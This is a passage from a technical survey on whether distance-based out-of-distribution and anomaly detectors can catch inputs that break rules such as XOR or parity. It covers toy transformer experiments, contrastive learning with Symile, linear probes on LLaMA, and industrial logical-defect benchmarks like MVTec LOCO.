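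| Embedding of the centre cell, before the transformer layers | 34–42 | 0 |
| Hidden state of the centre cell, after the transformer layers | 0–100 | 94–100 |
| Hidden states of all three cells, after the transformer layers | 72–100 | 95–100 |

Before the transformer layers, the vectors do not contain the answer. The 34–42% for the centre cell is not a partial success, because one of the three visible patterns with the same centre bit has the right label, so a random pick among them would be right a third of the time. After the layers, nearest-neighbour search usually works when given all three hidden states.

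The results for the centre cell's hidden state are less encouraging for distance-based detection. In at least one network, a random forest predicted the answer with at least 94% accuracy, while nearest neighbours scored 0%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can select the few coordinates that encode parity, whereas a Euclidean distance combines the differences across all 64. Gray found such coordinates, including a second-layer unit in one network whose activation averaged 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. So a network can compute the rule exactly and still place an input closest to examples with the wrong label.

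Successful networks were also uncommon after 50 passes through the training data, with only 8 of 80 runs reaching 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern. The average over all 80 was 10.6%, so the 72 failures must have averaged 4% or less. The failed networks nearly always gave the opposite answer, as a similarity predictor would. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the six patterns where every earlier run had failed.

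Recovery also depended on the indirect signal. On a more complicated rule over five cells, with 8 of 32 entries hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the transformer predicted several steps, but none did when it predicted only one. Average accuracy in the single-step runs was 63.1%, about the same as always giving the more common answer (62.5%). An ordinary image classifier is closer to the single-step case, because it learns from one label per input and has no later steps where a mistake would show up.

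Gray measured predicted labels and never computed an OOD score. The hidden pattern is also in-distribution, since it occurs in the training rows about as often as any other pattern and only its output is missing from the loss. A detector that stored the embeddings of all training inputs would therefore have stored this pattern too, and would accept it whether or not the network answered correctly. The failed runs are therefore examples of nearby errors, not missed violations. The task also differs from a check-bit rule because Gray's transformer had to compute parity to predict the next row. If every training input obeys a parity rule and the labels concern something else, the loss does not require the network to compute parity.

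Gray's second task used real held-out combinations. Each example applied two operators in a row to six-bit numbers, and the network had to identify the operators and apply them to a new number. There were seven operators, including XOR, AND and a left shift. For each of the 49 possible pairs, Gray trained separate models with that pair held out. Accuracy on the pairs seen in training was 88–94%. On the held-out pairs it averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, while nearest neighbours on the raw numbers scored 0% on every pair. A detector meant to flag the model's errors should therefore accept many examples of some new pairs and reject nearly all examples of others. It cannot do this from the novelty of a pair alone, since every held-out pair was equally absent from training.

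### Held-out strings that a network always gets wrong

A simpler experiment in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) also used held-out combinations. The task was to compute the parity of three bits, and the network was trained on six of the eight possible strings, leaving out 100 and 110.

| String | Parity | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | training |
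| 001 | 1 | training |
| 010 | 1 | training |
| 011 | 0 | training |
| 101 | 0 | training |
| 111 | 1 | training |
| 100 | 1 | held out |
| 110 | 0 | held out |

An ordinary fully connected network had an accuracy of 1.0 on the training strings and 0.0 on the held-out ones in all 25 runs. It may have learned a shortcut. In every training string whose third bit is 0, the first bit is also 0, so the parity equals the second bit. A network that applies this rule to the held-out strings answers 0 for 100 and 1 for 110, and both are wrong. Nearest-neighbour classification gives the same wrong answers, because the training strings closest to 100 are 000 and 101, which both have parity 0, and those closest to 110 both have parity 1.

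On the raw bits, a distance detector would easily catch both held-out strings. With class means, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.5 for each of the six training strings and 8.5 for both held-out strings. This is another case of a missing corner, with one extra bit, because a first bit of 1 never occurs with a third bit of 0 in training. So an input that the network always gets wrong can still be easy to detect, provided that the embedding preserves the missing pairing. Li reports only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the embedding does this. An accuracy of 0.0 means that the held-out embeddings lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but they could be close to the training embeddings there or far from all of them.

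Li also built a network that reached an accuracy of 1.0 on the held-out strings in all 25 runs. It first combines the first two bits into an intermediate vector *h*, and then combines *h* with the third bit. Added noise and a penalty on large activations push *h* towards as few distinct values as the training labels allow, which is two, one for each value of the XOR of the first two bits. The bits 10 and 01 then produce the same vector. The second stage therefore receives the same input for the unseen string 100 as for the training string 010, and correctly outputs 1. Accuracy fell back to 0.0 when Li removed the two-stage structure, the noise and penalty, or the training strings 001 and 011.

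From *h* onwards, 100 and 010 have the same embedding, so any distance score computed there treats them alike and accepts the held-out string. Li gives a computer-checked proof that networks of this kind generalise correctly, by showing that every intermediate value for a test input matches one that occurred in training. Where this guarantee holds, a distance detector that reads one of those values cannot tell the test input from a training input. This is a failure only if the detector is supposed to report every new combination, since the network makes no mistakes on these strings.

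### Why pairwise training misses a three-way rule

A third group of experiments examines embeddings directly. Contrastive learning trains a network to assign high similarity to matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, and low similarity to mismatched ones. CLIP does this for two types of data. A common extension to three types applies the CLIP loss to each pair of types and adds the results.

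Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting with Symile*, tested this extension on two random bits *a* and *b* and a third bit *c* = *a* XOR *b*. The task was to infer *b* from *a* and *c*, which together determine it. The pairwise method had an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Its loss trains the network to tell matching pairs of variables from mismatched ones. The variables here are two coin flips and their XOR, an example from Medina-Mardones and colleagues. No two of these variables share any information, so the network cannot reduce the loss by learning to tell the pairs apart.

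Better encoders would not solve the problem. Of the eight possible triples (*a*, *b*, *c*), four obey the rule and four violate it, and any two values, such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, occur together in one legal triple and one violation. Suppose a score adds one term for *a* and *b*, one for *b* and *c*, and one for *a* and *c*. Each term takes each of its four values once over the legal triples and once over the violations, so the two groups have the same average score. No score of this form can therefore rank all the legal triples above all the violations.

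The argument also applies to a Mahalanobis detector that concatenates three separately computed embeddings and fits one Gaussian to them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates, so each product involves at most two of the three variables. For XOR on single bits, the AUROC is therefore 0.5, as on the three-bit cube, however the separate encoders are trained.

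Symile, the method that Saporta and colleagues propose, replaces the pairwise products with a three-way product of the embeddings $r_a$, $r_b$ and $r_c$:

$$\langle r_a,r_b,r_c\rangle=\sum_{d} r_{a,d}\;r_{b,d}\;r_{c,d}$$

The product of the encoders' outputs can capture XOR with a single coordinate. If each encoder maps 0 to +1 and 1 to −1, the product is +1 for every triple that satisfies XOR and −1 for every triple that violates it.

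In a larger test, *a*, *b* and *c* were strings of five bits, and the model had to pick the right *b* out of 32 possibilities. *c* was the bitwise XOR of *a* and *b* in some examples and a copy of *a* in the rest. When every example followed XOR, Symile was always right, while pairwise CLIP stayed close to the guessing rate of 1 in 32.

The gap between Symile and pairwise CLIP depends on how much information the pairs of modalities carry. Saporta and colleagues built a dataset in which each text lists ten words in ten languages. One of the words names the object in an image, and the language of a spoken sentence identifies that word. Symile found an image of the right kind 88.2% of the time and pairwise CLIP 9.4%. CLIP could use the text to narrow a thousand classes down to ten, but could do no better than chance among those ten. The gap was smaller on hospital data, where the task was to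 pick a patient's chest X-ray out of ten using an ECG and blood tests. Symile scored 43.5% and CLIP 38.7%.

Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025) repeated the XOR test with more methods in *The More, the Merrier*. Their own method, ConFu, feeds two of the three items into a small fusion network and trains the network's output to match the embedding of the third. When every example followed XOR, Symile reached perfect accuracy with embeddings of 8 numbers, and ConFu solved the task with 64. TRIANGLE, which measures similarity by the area of the triangle between three embeddings, and GRAM, which uses the volume they span, both failed even with 1,024. In a separate comparison using embeddings of 128 numbers, neither exceeded 15% accuracy at any mixture of XOR and copied examples.

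Koutoupis and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the form of these losses and not the size of the embeddings. Geometric measures can still capture XOR, at least for single bits. For example, *a* can be embedded as (1,0,0) for 0 and (0,0,1) for 1, *b* as (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), and *c* as (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). The three vectors then span zero volume for every legal triple and a nonzero volume for every violation. Training on five-bit strings, however, did not produce an arrangement that worked.

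These experiments tested whether a model can retrieve a missing item, not whether it can detect OOD inputs, and a detector would need to use the resulting embeddings correctly. Saporta and colleagues note that a high Symile score means that a triple is probable, but does not show whether its three vectors are close together. A natural detector would therefore flag triples with a low score, whereas fitting a Gaussian to the joined vectors would discard what the training had achieved. ConFu's vectors are better suited to distance-based detection, because ConFu compares the fused vector for *a* and *b* with the vector for *c* by a dot product, which ranks vectors of equal length just as distance does. A violation should then show up as a large distance between the two vectors, even when each is close to vectors from the training data.

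## What trained embeddings keep of feature combinations

Most distance-based detectors run on networks trained for another purpose, usually to classify images or predict text. They can detect a broken rule only if that training made the embedding reflect the rule strongly enough to change distances.

### What a classifier can afford to ignore

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $x_1$, with occasional random flips, so the best classifier uses $x_1$ alone. A network that ignores $x_2$ gives the input (1, 1000) the same embedding as (1, 0), even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse and note that one cannot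 tell from the training data whether it is a fault. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, a value of 1000 deserves attention, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it is correct.

A rule relating the features also lets a classifier ignore some of them. In the eight-bit strings with a check bit, the last bit of every legal string follows from the other seven, so any label that depends on the string can be worked out from those seven. A network that never reads the check bit can therefore fit its training data perfectly, but it gives every violation the same embedding as the legal string that differs only in the last bit. A network that reads all eight bits can achieve the same loss, so training could produce either. Likewise, a network that learns to name the connector type from pictures of correct assemblies can use the ports, the cable colour or both, but its embeddings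 can reveal a mismatch only if they keep both.

To prevent collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. Their network compares each embedding with one centre per class, using a similarity $K_c$ that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\rVert_2^2-1\Big]^2$$

The gradient penalty pushes the network to respond to small changes in the input neither too strongly nor too weakly. Penalizing only strong responses did much worse on a two-dimensional test problem, and would allow a constant function, which ignores the input. The paper acknowledges, however, that the penalty has no effect in directions orthogonal to the gradient. In the two-feature example, a network could satisfy it by responding to $x_1$ while ignoring $x_2$. Even complete sensitivity would not solve parity, because an embedding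 that preserved every distance between inputs would only reproduce the distances between raw bit strings, which already fail.

### Compression towards the class directions

Training can remove whole groups of features from an embedding. *Beyond the Class Subspace* studies networks whose training images all come from one visual setting, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Features that all the classes share, such as those of the sensor or the staining, don't help tell the classes apart. The classification loss therefore does nothing to preserve these features, and the usual penalty on large weights tends to remove them. The paper calls this domain-sensitivity collapse.

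It measures the collapse by effective rank. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the embedding's total variance along its $i$-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

The embeddings in the main experiments had 2,048 coordinates, but on six of the eight datasets their effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of training classes. For comparison, variance spread evenly over ten directions gives an effective rank of 10. Some signal remained outside the dominant directions, where OOD images had more energy on average than ID images in 28 of 30 data splits on those six datasets.

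The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, gives the network a second task. The teacher is DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without labels. The method removes the directions that separate the classes from the teacher's embedding of each training image, then trains the student network to predict the remainder. After training, the student runs without the teacher. The table gives error rates averaged over the eight datasets. Each rate is the share of ID images that the detector falsely flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD images, which is the reverse of the usual FPR95 convention.

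| Detector | Images from other domains | Held-out classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis, teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary training | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, teacher-guided training | 22.7% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis on the teacher's own embedding | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Like a shared sensor, a rule that every class obeys gives no information about the label, so the theory predicts that classifier training will tend to suppress it. It is unclear whether the remedy would restore it, because the student can recover only what the teacher encodes. The teacher's embedding was nearly perfect at detecting foreign images but the worst of the five at detecting unfamiliar classes within the familiar setting. The experiments did not test rule violations directly, since none of the OOD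 images was a forbidden combination of familiar parts.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a less severe problem, where the signal survives but a few high-variance directions mask it. Suppose an input's distance to its neighbour is typically 0.5 in the dominant directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.05 in the remaining ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An anomaly that doubles the distance in the remaining directions to 0.10 raises the total distance only from 0.502 to 0.510, which is much less than its ordinary variation. Measured separately, the same anomaly is a change of five standard deviations.

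D-KNN uses this fact. It splits the embedding into dominant and residual parts, runs a nearest-neighbour search in each, expresses both distances in standard deviations from the ID average, and adds them with a chosen weight. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 over seven OOD sets from 36.8% to 26.7%. On handwritten digits, FPR95 fell from 31.3% to 2.3%, although a simple score based on the classifier's outputs already accepted only 0.01% of the digits as ID.

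Amplifying the residual part does not always help. On ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and it did worse than plain nearest neighbours on two of the seven OOD sets. The Mahalanobis score, which amplifies every low-variance direction, accepted all the handwritten digits in the CIFAR-100 test. Peng and colleagues prove that their calibrated score separates ID from OOD inputs as the spread of ID scores shrinks to zero, but the proof assumes a fixed gap between the two groups. That gap does not exist if training has removed the rule from the embedding entirely.

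### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues conclude more broadly from such failures that checking for unusual embeddings is the wrong way to detect OOD inputs. They argue that the embeddings of OOD and ID inputs may overlap, as the dogs' did with the cats', or may differ in a few directions that the detector cannot identify without seeing the OOD data.

To estimate how much error comes from overlap between ID and OOD embeddings and how much from the directions the score uses, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "Oracle", to separate the two groups using labelled examples of both. They tested four ImageNet networks on three OOD sets and attributed the Oracle's remaining errors to overlap. For the two vision transformers, restricting the Mahalanobis score to the best directions for each OOD set closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary score and the Oracle.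 Overlap decreased only slowly as networks got larger. Even a very large DINOv2 model had more than 5% error from overlap on a difficult OOD set.

However, the Oracle is a doubtful upper limit for rule-structured inputs. Li and colleagues say that no method using the same embedding could correct its errors, but the Oracle is linear, so its errors can come from an XOR rule rather than from overlap between the classes. On the three-bit cube, logistic regression between legal and illegal corners ends with every weight at zero and an AUROC of 0.5, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector that has stored all four legal corners separates them perfectly.

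In another experiment, which bears directly on the Mahalanobis score, they fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet embeddings of a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to the ID data got worse, but OOD detection improved at every step. This seems to conflict with the theory of domain-sensitivity collapse, in which the useful signal lies in low-variance directions. The two are probably compatible because the best directions differ from one OOD set to another.

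They also doubt that training on some OOD examples would solve the problem. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two in-distribution classes. Their argument shows that detection from a classifier's embedding is not guaranteed to work. Whether it fails on a particular rule depends on what information the embedding happens to keep.

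Balachandran (2026) presents a later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable*, as a complement to this argument. The paper investigates a puzzling AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. Memos were the supposed OOD class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data contained them, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution. Removing memos from training raised the AUROC to 0.911. Some poor results on near-OOD data may come from benchmark mistakes, which are easier to fix than the conceptual problem that Li and colleagues describe.

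Even after the correction, detectors did not find all the OOD signal that was present. Across 19 clean settings, a linear reader trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The gap was especially wide for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where the reader reached 0.88 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the reader used 77 measurements of how the embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour baselines used the plain embedding.

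### When a linear probe can read an XOR

Trained embeddings can also contain more than their training seems to require. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. If a probe can read a feature, the feature is said to be linearly represented. Suppose an embedding represents two binary features $a$ and $b$ by adding a fixed vector for each:

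$$x(a,b)=m+a\,u+b\,v$$

Let $s(a,b)$ be the probe's weighted sum minus its threshold, so that the probe outputs 1 when $s$ is positive. Because the embedding is additive, $s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(0,1)+s(1,0)$. To compute XOR, the probe would need both terms on the right to be positive and both terms on the left to be zero or negative, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. The probe can compute AND if its threshold is high enough that only the two features together exceed it. It can also reach 75% accuracy on XOR by computing OR, which differs from XOR on one of the four inputs.

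The obstacle disappears if the embedding also contains an interaction term $ab\,c$, where the vector $c$ is not a linear combination of $u$ and $v$. Separate probes can then recover $a$, $b$ and $ab$, and since $a \text{ XOR } b = a+b-2ab$, another probe can recover the XOR. Without noise, $c$ can be arbitrarily small, so it is enough that the network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present.

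Experiments in 2024 on the language model LLaMA-2-13B found such XORs even where the model had no evident use for them. The inputs were true and false statements about the locations of cities, and their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Probes on the model's embedding of the final full stop could read which name began the input, whether the statement was negated, and the XOR of the two. For every pair of features in the experiments, some probe read the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Subtracting the average embedding of negated statements from each negated statement's embedding, and doing the same for unnegated statements, made negation unreadable, but its XOR with the name remained readable.

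Informal replications gave less clear results. In another language model, probes identified both the name and the sentiment of a product review with more than 90% accuracy, but they identified the XOR of the two with at most 75% accuracy, no better than predicting OR instead. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer.

One proposed explanation is chance, since a large network mixes its inputs in so many non-linear ways that some direction may happen to match the XOR. Shuffling LLaMA's weights, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the model learned, did not reproduce the result. That counts against pure chance, though a shuffled network may also represent the original features badly. Random layers did make XORs readable in artificial data where the input stored each feature redundantly. Another possibility is that the model computes many useful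 features, each slightly correlated with "$a$ and $b$", and the probe combines these weak correlations. The model may also have learned to compute some XORs because they are useful. For example, a negation reverses the truth of a statement, so the XOR of "contains *not*" with another feature could well be useful.

A toy model supports a by-product explanation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 binary inputs, of which only three were active at a time. The networks had one layer of neurons that output zero when their weighted input is negative, followed by a linear readout. Almost every input weight settled on one of two values, one positive and one negative. For any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: A has positive weights for both, B1 only for $v_1$, B2 only for $v_2$, and C for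 neither. With typical weights, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | A | B1 | B2 | C | $\tfrac{20}{3}(\text{B1}+\text{B2}-2\text{C})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout for AND is 4(A + C − B1 − B2). Newgas notes that other weights on the same four groups give any other truth table, and the last column shows this for XOR. XOR can therefore be read from a network that learned only AND.

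However, the XOR is harder to read than a single input. The weight vector that recovers $v_1$ from the four groups has length 6.8, and the one that recovers the XOR has length 16.3. When a probe's output differs by 1 between two sets of inputs, the distance between those sets along the probe's direction is 1 divided by the length of its weight vector. Changing the XOR therefore moves the embedding less than half as far along the XOR probe's direction as changing a single input moves it along that input's probe direction. The circuit extends to three inputs with eight groups of neurons, but Newgas warns that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

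An embedding can also hold only a limited number of XORs. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible XORs, counting those of three or more features. A theorem by Forster about matrices of plus and minus signs implies that linear probes can read all of them without error only if the embedding has at least $2^{n/2}-1$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, too few for 25 features. So the finding about pairs cannot extend to every parity of many features, and the Mahalanobis score on raw bits fails on parities of three or more.

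### Readable, but too faint to change a distance

A probe learns from labelled examples which direction to use, and a small difference along that direction is enough if it is consistent. Euclidean distance combines the differences in all directions, so a feature's influence depends on how far it moves the embedding.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on 32-bit vectors to output the value of one bit and the parity of four others. It predicted both perfectly on held-out data, and both mattered equally to its task. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the single bit explained far more of the variance than the parity did. A plot of the two leading principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the single bit, with hardly any effect of parity. Parity was encoded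 in later components, so a detector that keeps only the leading ones would discard it.

The gap arises partly because the network learned the single bit first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on parity before adding the single bit, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", and these lead to different internal patterns. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that a large network tends to mix several such solutions, which spreads the feature thinly over many dimensions. Consistent with this, the gap disappeared when the network was trained on parity first and the measurement counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, not just their parity.

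The LLaMA experiments suggest the same. Negation and the name appeared in the first and third principal components of the embeddings, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained only on statements that begin with "Alice:" cannot distinguish truth from the XOR of truth and the name, so it learns both. The XOR part gives the wrong answer on statements that begin with "Bob:", but the probe still worked well on them, so the XOR must have been weaker than truth. Probes trained on unnegated statements transferred less well to negated ones, which suggests that the XOR of truth and negation, for which the model has the most obvious use, is comparatively strong.

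Detectors differ in how well they pick up a faint signal. Suppose an embedding has 100 ordinary coordinates with variance 1 and one more that is 0 for even strings and 0.5 for odd ones, plus noise with standard deviation 0.05. All the training strings are even. A probe that thresholds this parity coordinate at 0.25 would make fewer than one error in a million. In a nearest-neighbour search, an odd string's parity adds only 0.25 to a squared distance that averages about 200 between two random inputs, which is too little to detect. The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance of the parity coordinate, so odd parity adds (0.5/0.05)² = 100 to a score that averages about 101 for even strings, and the odd string is easy to detect. But if shrinkage adds 0.1 to every variance, odd parity adds only about 2.4, and the AUROC falls to roughly 0.55.

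The Mahalanobis score works in this example because it gives heavy weight to deviations in directions with tiny variance. The covariance experiment of Li and colleagues showed that giving these directions less weight worked better on ordinary OOD images. Tuning a detector on standard benchmarks may therefore lead to settings that hide a rule the embedding encodes only faintly. The example also assumes that the network computes parity even though every training string has even parity. A pretrained language model might do so because its earlier training covered more varied data, but training only on the legal strings would not push a classifier to do so.

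### Predicting errors from the angle between features

The geometry of an embedding can also be used without measuring how far an input lies from the training data. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, start from the observation that language models store more features than they have dimensions, so some of the feature directions must be close to one another. Their hypothesis is that two features whose directions are close interfere when both are active, and that the model then fails to combine them. They define the interference of a set of features with directions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ as

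$$\mathrm{CI}=\max_i\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\neq i}\lvert\cos(a_i,a_j)\rvert$$

For two features, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 when the directions coincide.

One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately. They computed an interference score from two directions, one from the model's embedding of "author of *1984*" and the other from its embedding of "birth year of George Orwell", each after subtracting the average for similar prompts. They did not give the model the combined question when computing the score. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy tended to fall as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. They calculated this correlation across groups of questions sorted by interference,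 so it overstates how well the score predicts any single answer. The relationship was similar in two larger models, in small transformers that learned to carry out commands like "jump twice" from a limited share of the possible commands, and in models recalling facts in various languages, except for one model in Chinese.

Lu and colleagues' score predicts error rather than unfamiliarity, and they did not compare it with a distance-based detector. But the angle between two features can differ from pair to pair even when all the pairs are equally new, as Gray's held-out operator pairs were, so the score can distinguish pairs that novelty alone cannot.

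Distance would probably be least useful when the angle between feature directions is small. If two features have directions of length 1 at a right angle, an input with only the first lies 1.41 from an input with only the second. At 20 degrees, the distance is 0.35. Confusable features therefore bring different combinations closer together in the embedding. If the hypothesis of Lu and colleagues is right, the combinations that a model is most likely to get wrong would tend to be the ones a distance-based detector is most likely to accept.

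## Images with normal parts in a wrong arrangement

Industrial inspection is the best natural test of rule violations, because researchers know the rules a product must obey and can assemble faulty examples on purpose. The standard benchmark is MVTec LOCO AD, from the machine-vision company MVTec. It contains 3,644 images of five products, with 2,076 defect-free images for training and validation and 1,568 images for testing.

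| Product | What every correct image shows | One logical defect |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | Two tangerines and a nectarine on the left, cereal and a nut mix in a fixed ratio on the right | Too much of the nut mix |
| Screw bag | Two washers, two nuts, one long and one short screw | Two long screws and no short one |
| Pushpins | One pushpin in each compartment | An empty compartment |
| Splicing connectors | Two connectors of the same type and one cable of the matching colour | A second cable |
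| Juice bottle | One of three juices, a matching fruit icon, a second label and a fixed fill level | A banana icon on orange juice |

The test set also contains structural defects, such as a broken screw or a bent pushpin, which add something locally new to the image. Researchers score structural and logical defects separately, each against the same correct images. In an older benchmark, MVTec AD, only 37 of the 1,258 defective images break a logical rule, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method can detect wrong arrangements.

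Logical defects often have no definite location. If a bottle of orange juice has a cherry icon, either the juice or the icon could be the mistake, and MVTec's annotators marked both. *PUAD* (2024) calls anomalies that cannot be assigned to one place "unpicturable". XOR has the same property, since a bit is only wrong in combination with the other bit.

### How PatchCore scores an image

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, is a nearest-neighbour detector that stores pieces of images instead of whole ones. It runs each normal image through a network pretrained on ImageNet. The outputs of two middle layers give a grid of vectors, each describing one region of the image. PatchCore then averages each vector with its neighbours on the grid to produce a patch vector. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection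 via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a version that produces 784 patch vectors per image, or about 200,000 for a typical product with 200–300 training images.

PatchCore then thins out this collection. It repeatedly keeps the vector that lies farthest from those already kept, so unusual but normal patches survive. The vectors that remain form the memory bank $\mathcal M$. For a test image $x$ with patch vectors $P(x)$, the detector finds the closest stored vector to each patch and takes the largest of these distances:

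$$s^*(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\;\lVert p-m\rVert_2$$

A final adjustment raises the score if the closest stored vector is isolated. One strange patch is enough to flag an image, so the method suits detecting scratches and cracks.

The score ignores how many patches match the same stored vector and where in the image they lie. If a bag has a third washer, every washer patch still resembles a stored washer patch, and if a washer is missing, the gap looks like any other empty part of a bag. MVTec's researchers showed the same problem in a different patch-based detector, which they trained on images of exactly one black circle on a white background. It detected a circle of the wrong colour but missed a second black circle.

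PatchCore can even miss an XOR of two features, which a Mahalanobis score on clean bits catches. Suppose one patch shows a connector and another shows the cable. The memory bank holds both connector types and both cable colours, so all four combinations score zero. The detector never compares the two patches, so it can detect a mismatch only if a single patch covers both parts. A patch-based detector can therefore catch two pushpins in one compartment, although that defect counts as logical.

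Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, reran PatchCore on the benchmark and measured these AUROCs, in percent:

| Product | Structural defects | Logical defects |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | 73.8 | 84.1 |
| Juice bottle | 88.9 | 83.1 |
| Pushpins | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Screw bag | 89.5 | 54.8 |
| Splicing connectors | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| Average | 81.6 | 69.6 |

The screw bag fits the explanation best, since PatchCore finds most damaged parts but is close to chance at detecting wrong sets of parts. The breakfast box shows the opposite pattern, presumably because many of its logical defects also create unusual patches, such as where food covers a normally empty area. Another team's run of PatchCore gave higher averages, but it also scored better on structural defects (87.7%) than on logical ones (79.7%). On MVTec AD, PatchCore reaches 99.1%.

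Better patch features do not solve the problem. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Dinomaly, a 2025 method that reconstructs patch features, reached 93.0% on structural defects but only 73.7% on logical defects, and 50.4% on the screw bag's logical defects. A better distance between patches is unlikely to help either. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) rescales the patch vectors by their covariance before the nearest-neighbour search. Together with a new way of building the memory bank, this raised the average AUROC on three industrial datasets from 0.981 to 0.986. The paper does not test the method on LOCO, and the covariance matrix describes how coordinates vary within a patch, not how one patch depends on another.

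### A bottleneck for the whole image

MVTec's researchers published a detector called GCAD (Global Context Anomaly Detection) along with the dataset. One half detects unfamiliar patches. A network trained only on normal images predicts a pretrained network's description of each patch, and large errors indicate structural defects.

The other half of GCAD checks the arrangement. An encoder compresses the whole image into 32 numbers and is trained to reproduce all the patch descriptions from them. The 32 numbers can capture the normal arrangements but not every possible one, so the encoder tends to reproduce faulty arrangements poorly. But its reproductions are blurry even for normal images, and comparing them directly with the true descriptions caused many false alarms. GCAD therefore trains another network, without the 32-number bottleneck, to match the encoder's output on normal images. This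 network can rely on local details alone, so the two outputs differ when the arrangement is wrong. The score is the size of that difference. A larger bottleneck made GCAD slightly worse at detecting logical defects, because the encoder could then copy parts of the input.

GCAD averaged 86.0% on logical defects. It scored 100% on juice bottles and 97.5% on pushpins, but only 56.0% on screw bags, where the parts can lie almost anywhere. Its published failures include a bag with an extra washer. GCAD computes the distance between two networks' outputs for the same image, rather than between an input and the training data, so it is not a distance-based detector in the usual sense.

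### Distances between whole images

Measuring distance to the training data can also work if the detector compares whole images. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) treats an image as an unordered set of pieces. It projects the pieces' vectors onto random directions and records the share of projected values below various thresholds, which gives a summary much like a collection of histograms. The detector then measures the distance between these summaries instead of between patches.

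*PUAD* summarizes an image even more simply, by averaging its feature vectors over all positions. It fits one Gaussian to the averages of the normal images and scores a test image by the Mahalanobis distance from its average to that Gaussian. Adding this score to EfficientAD, a fast detector with a local and a global part, raised the AUROC on logical defects from 86.8% to 92.0% but lowered it on structural defects from 94.7% to 94.1%.

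An average over patches can reveal a wrong count. Suppose an image has 784 patches, each washer covers ten of them, and one feature coordinate is 1 on washers and 0 elsewhere. The coordinate averages 20/784, or 0.026, with two washers and 0.038 with three. If overlaps and tilted washers make the normal average vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, adding a third washer shifts the average by more than six standard deviations. PatchCore's largest patch distance would be zero in both cases. However, the average does not change if two parts swap places.

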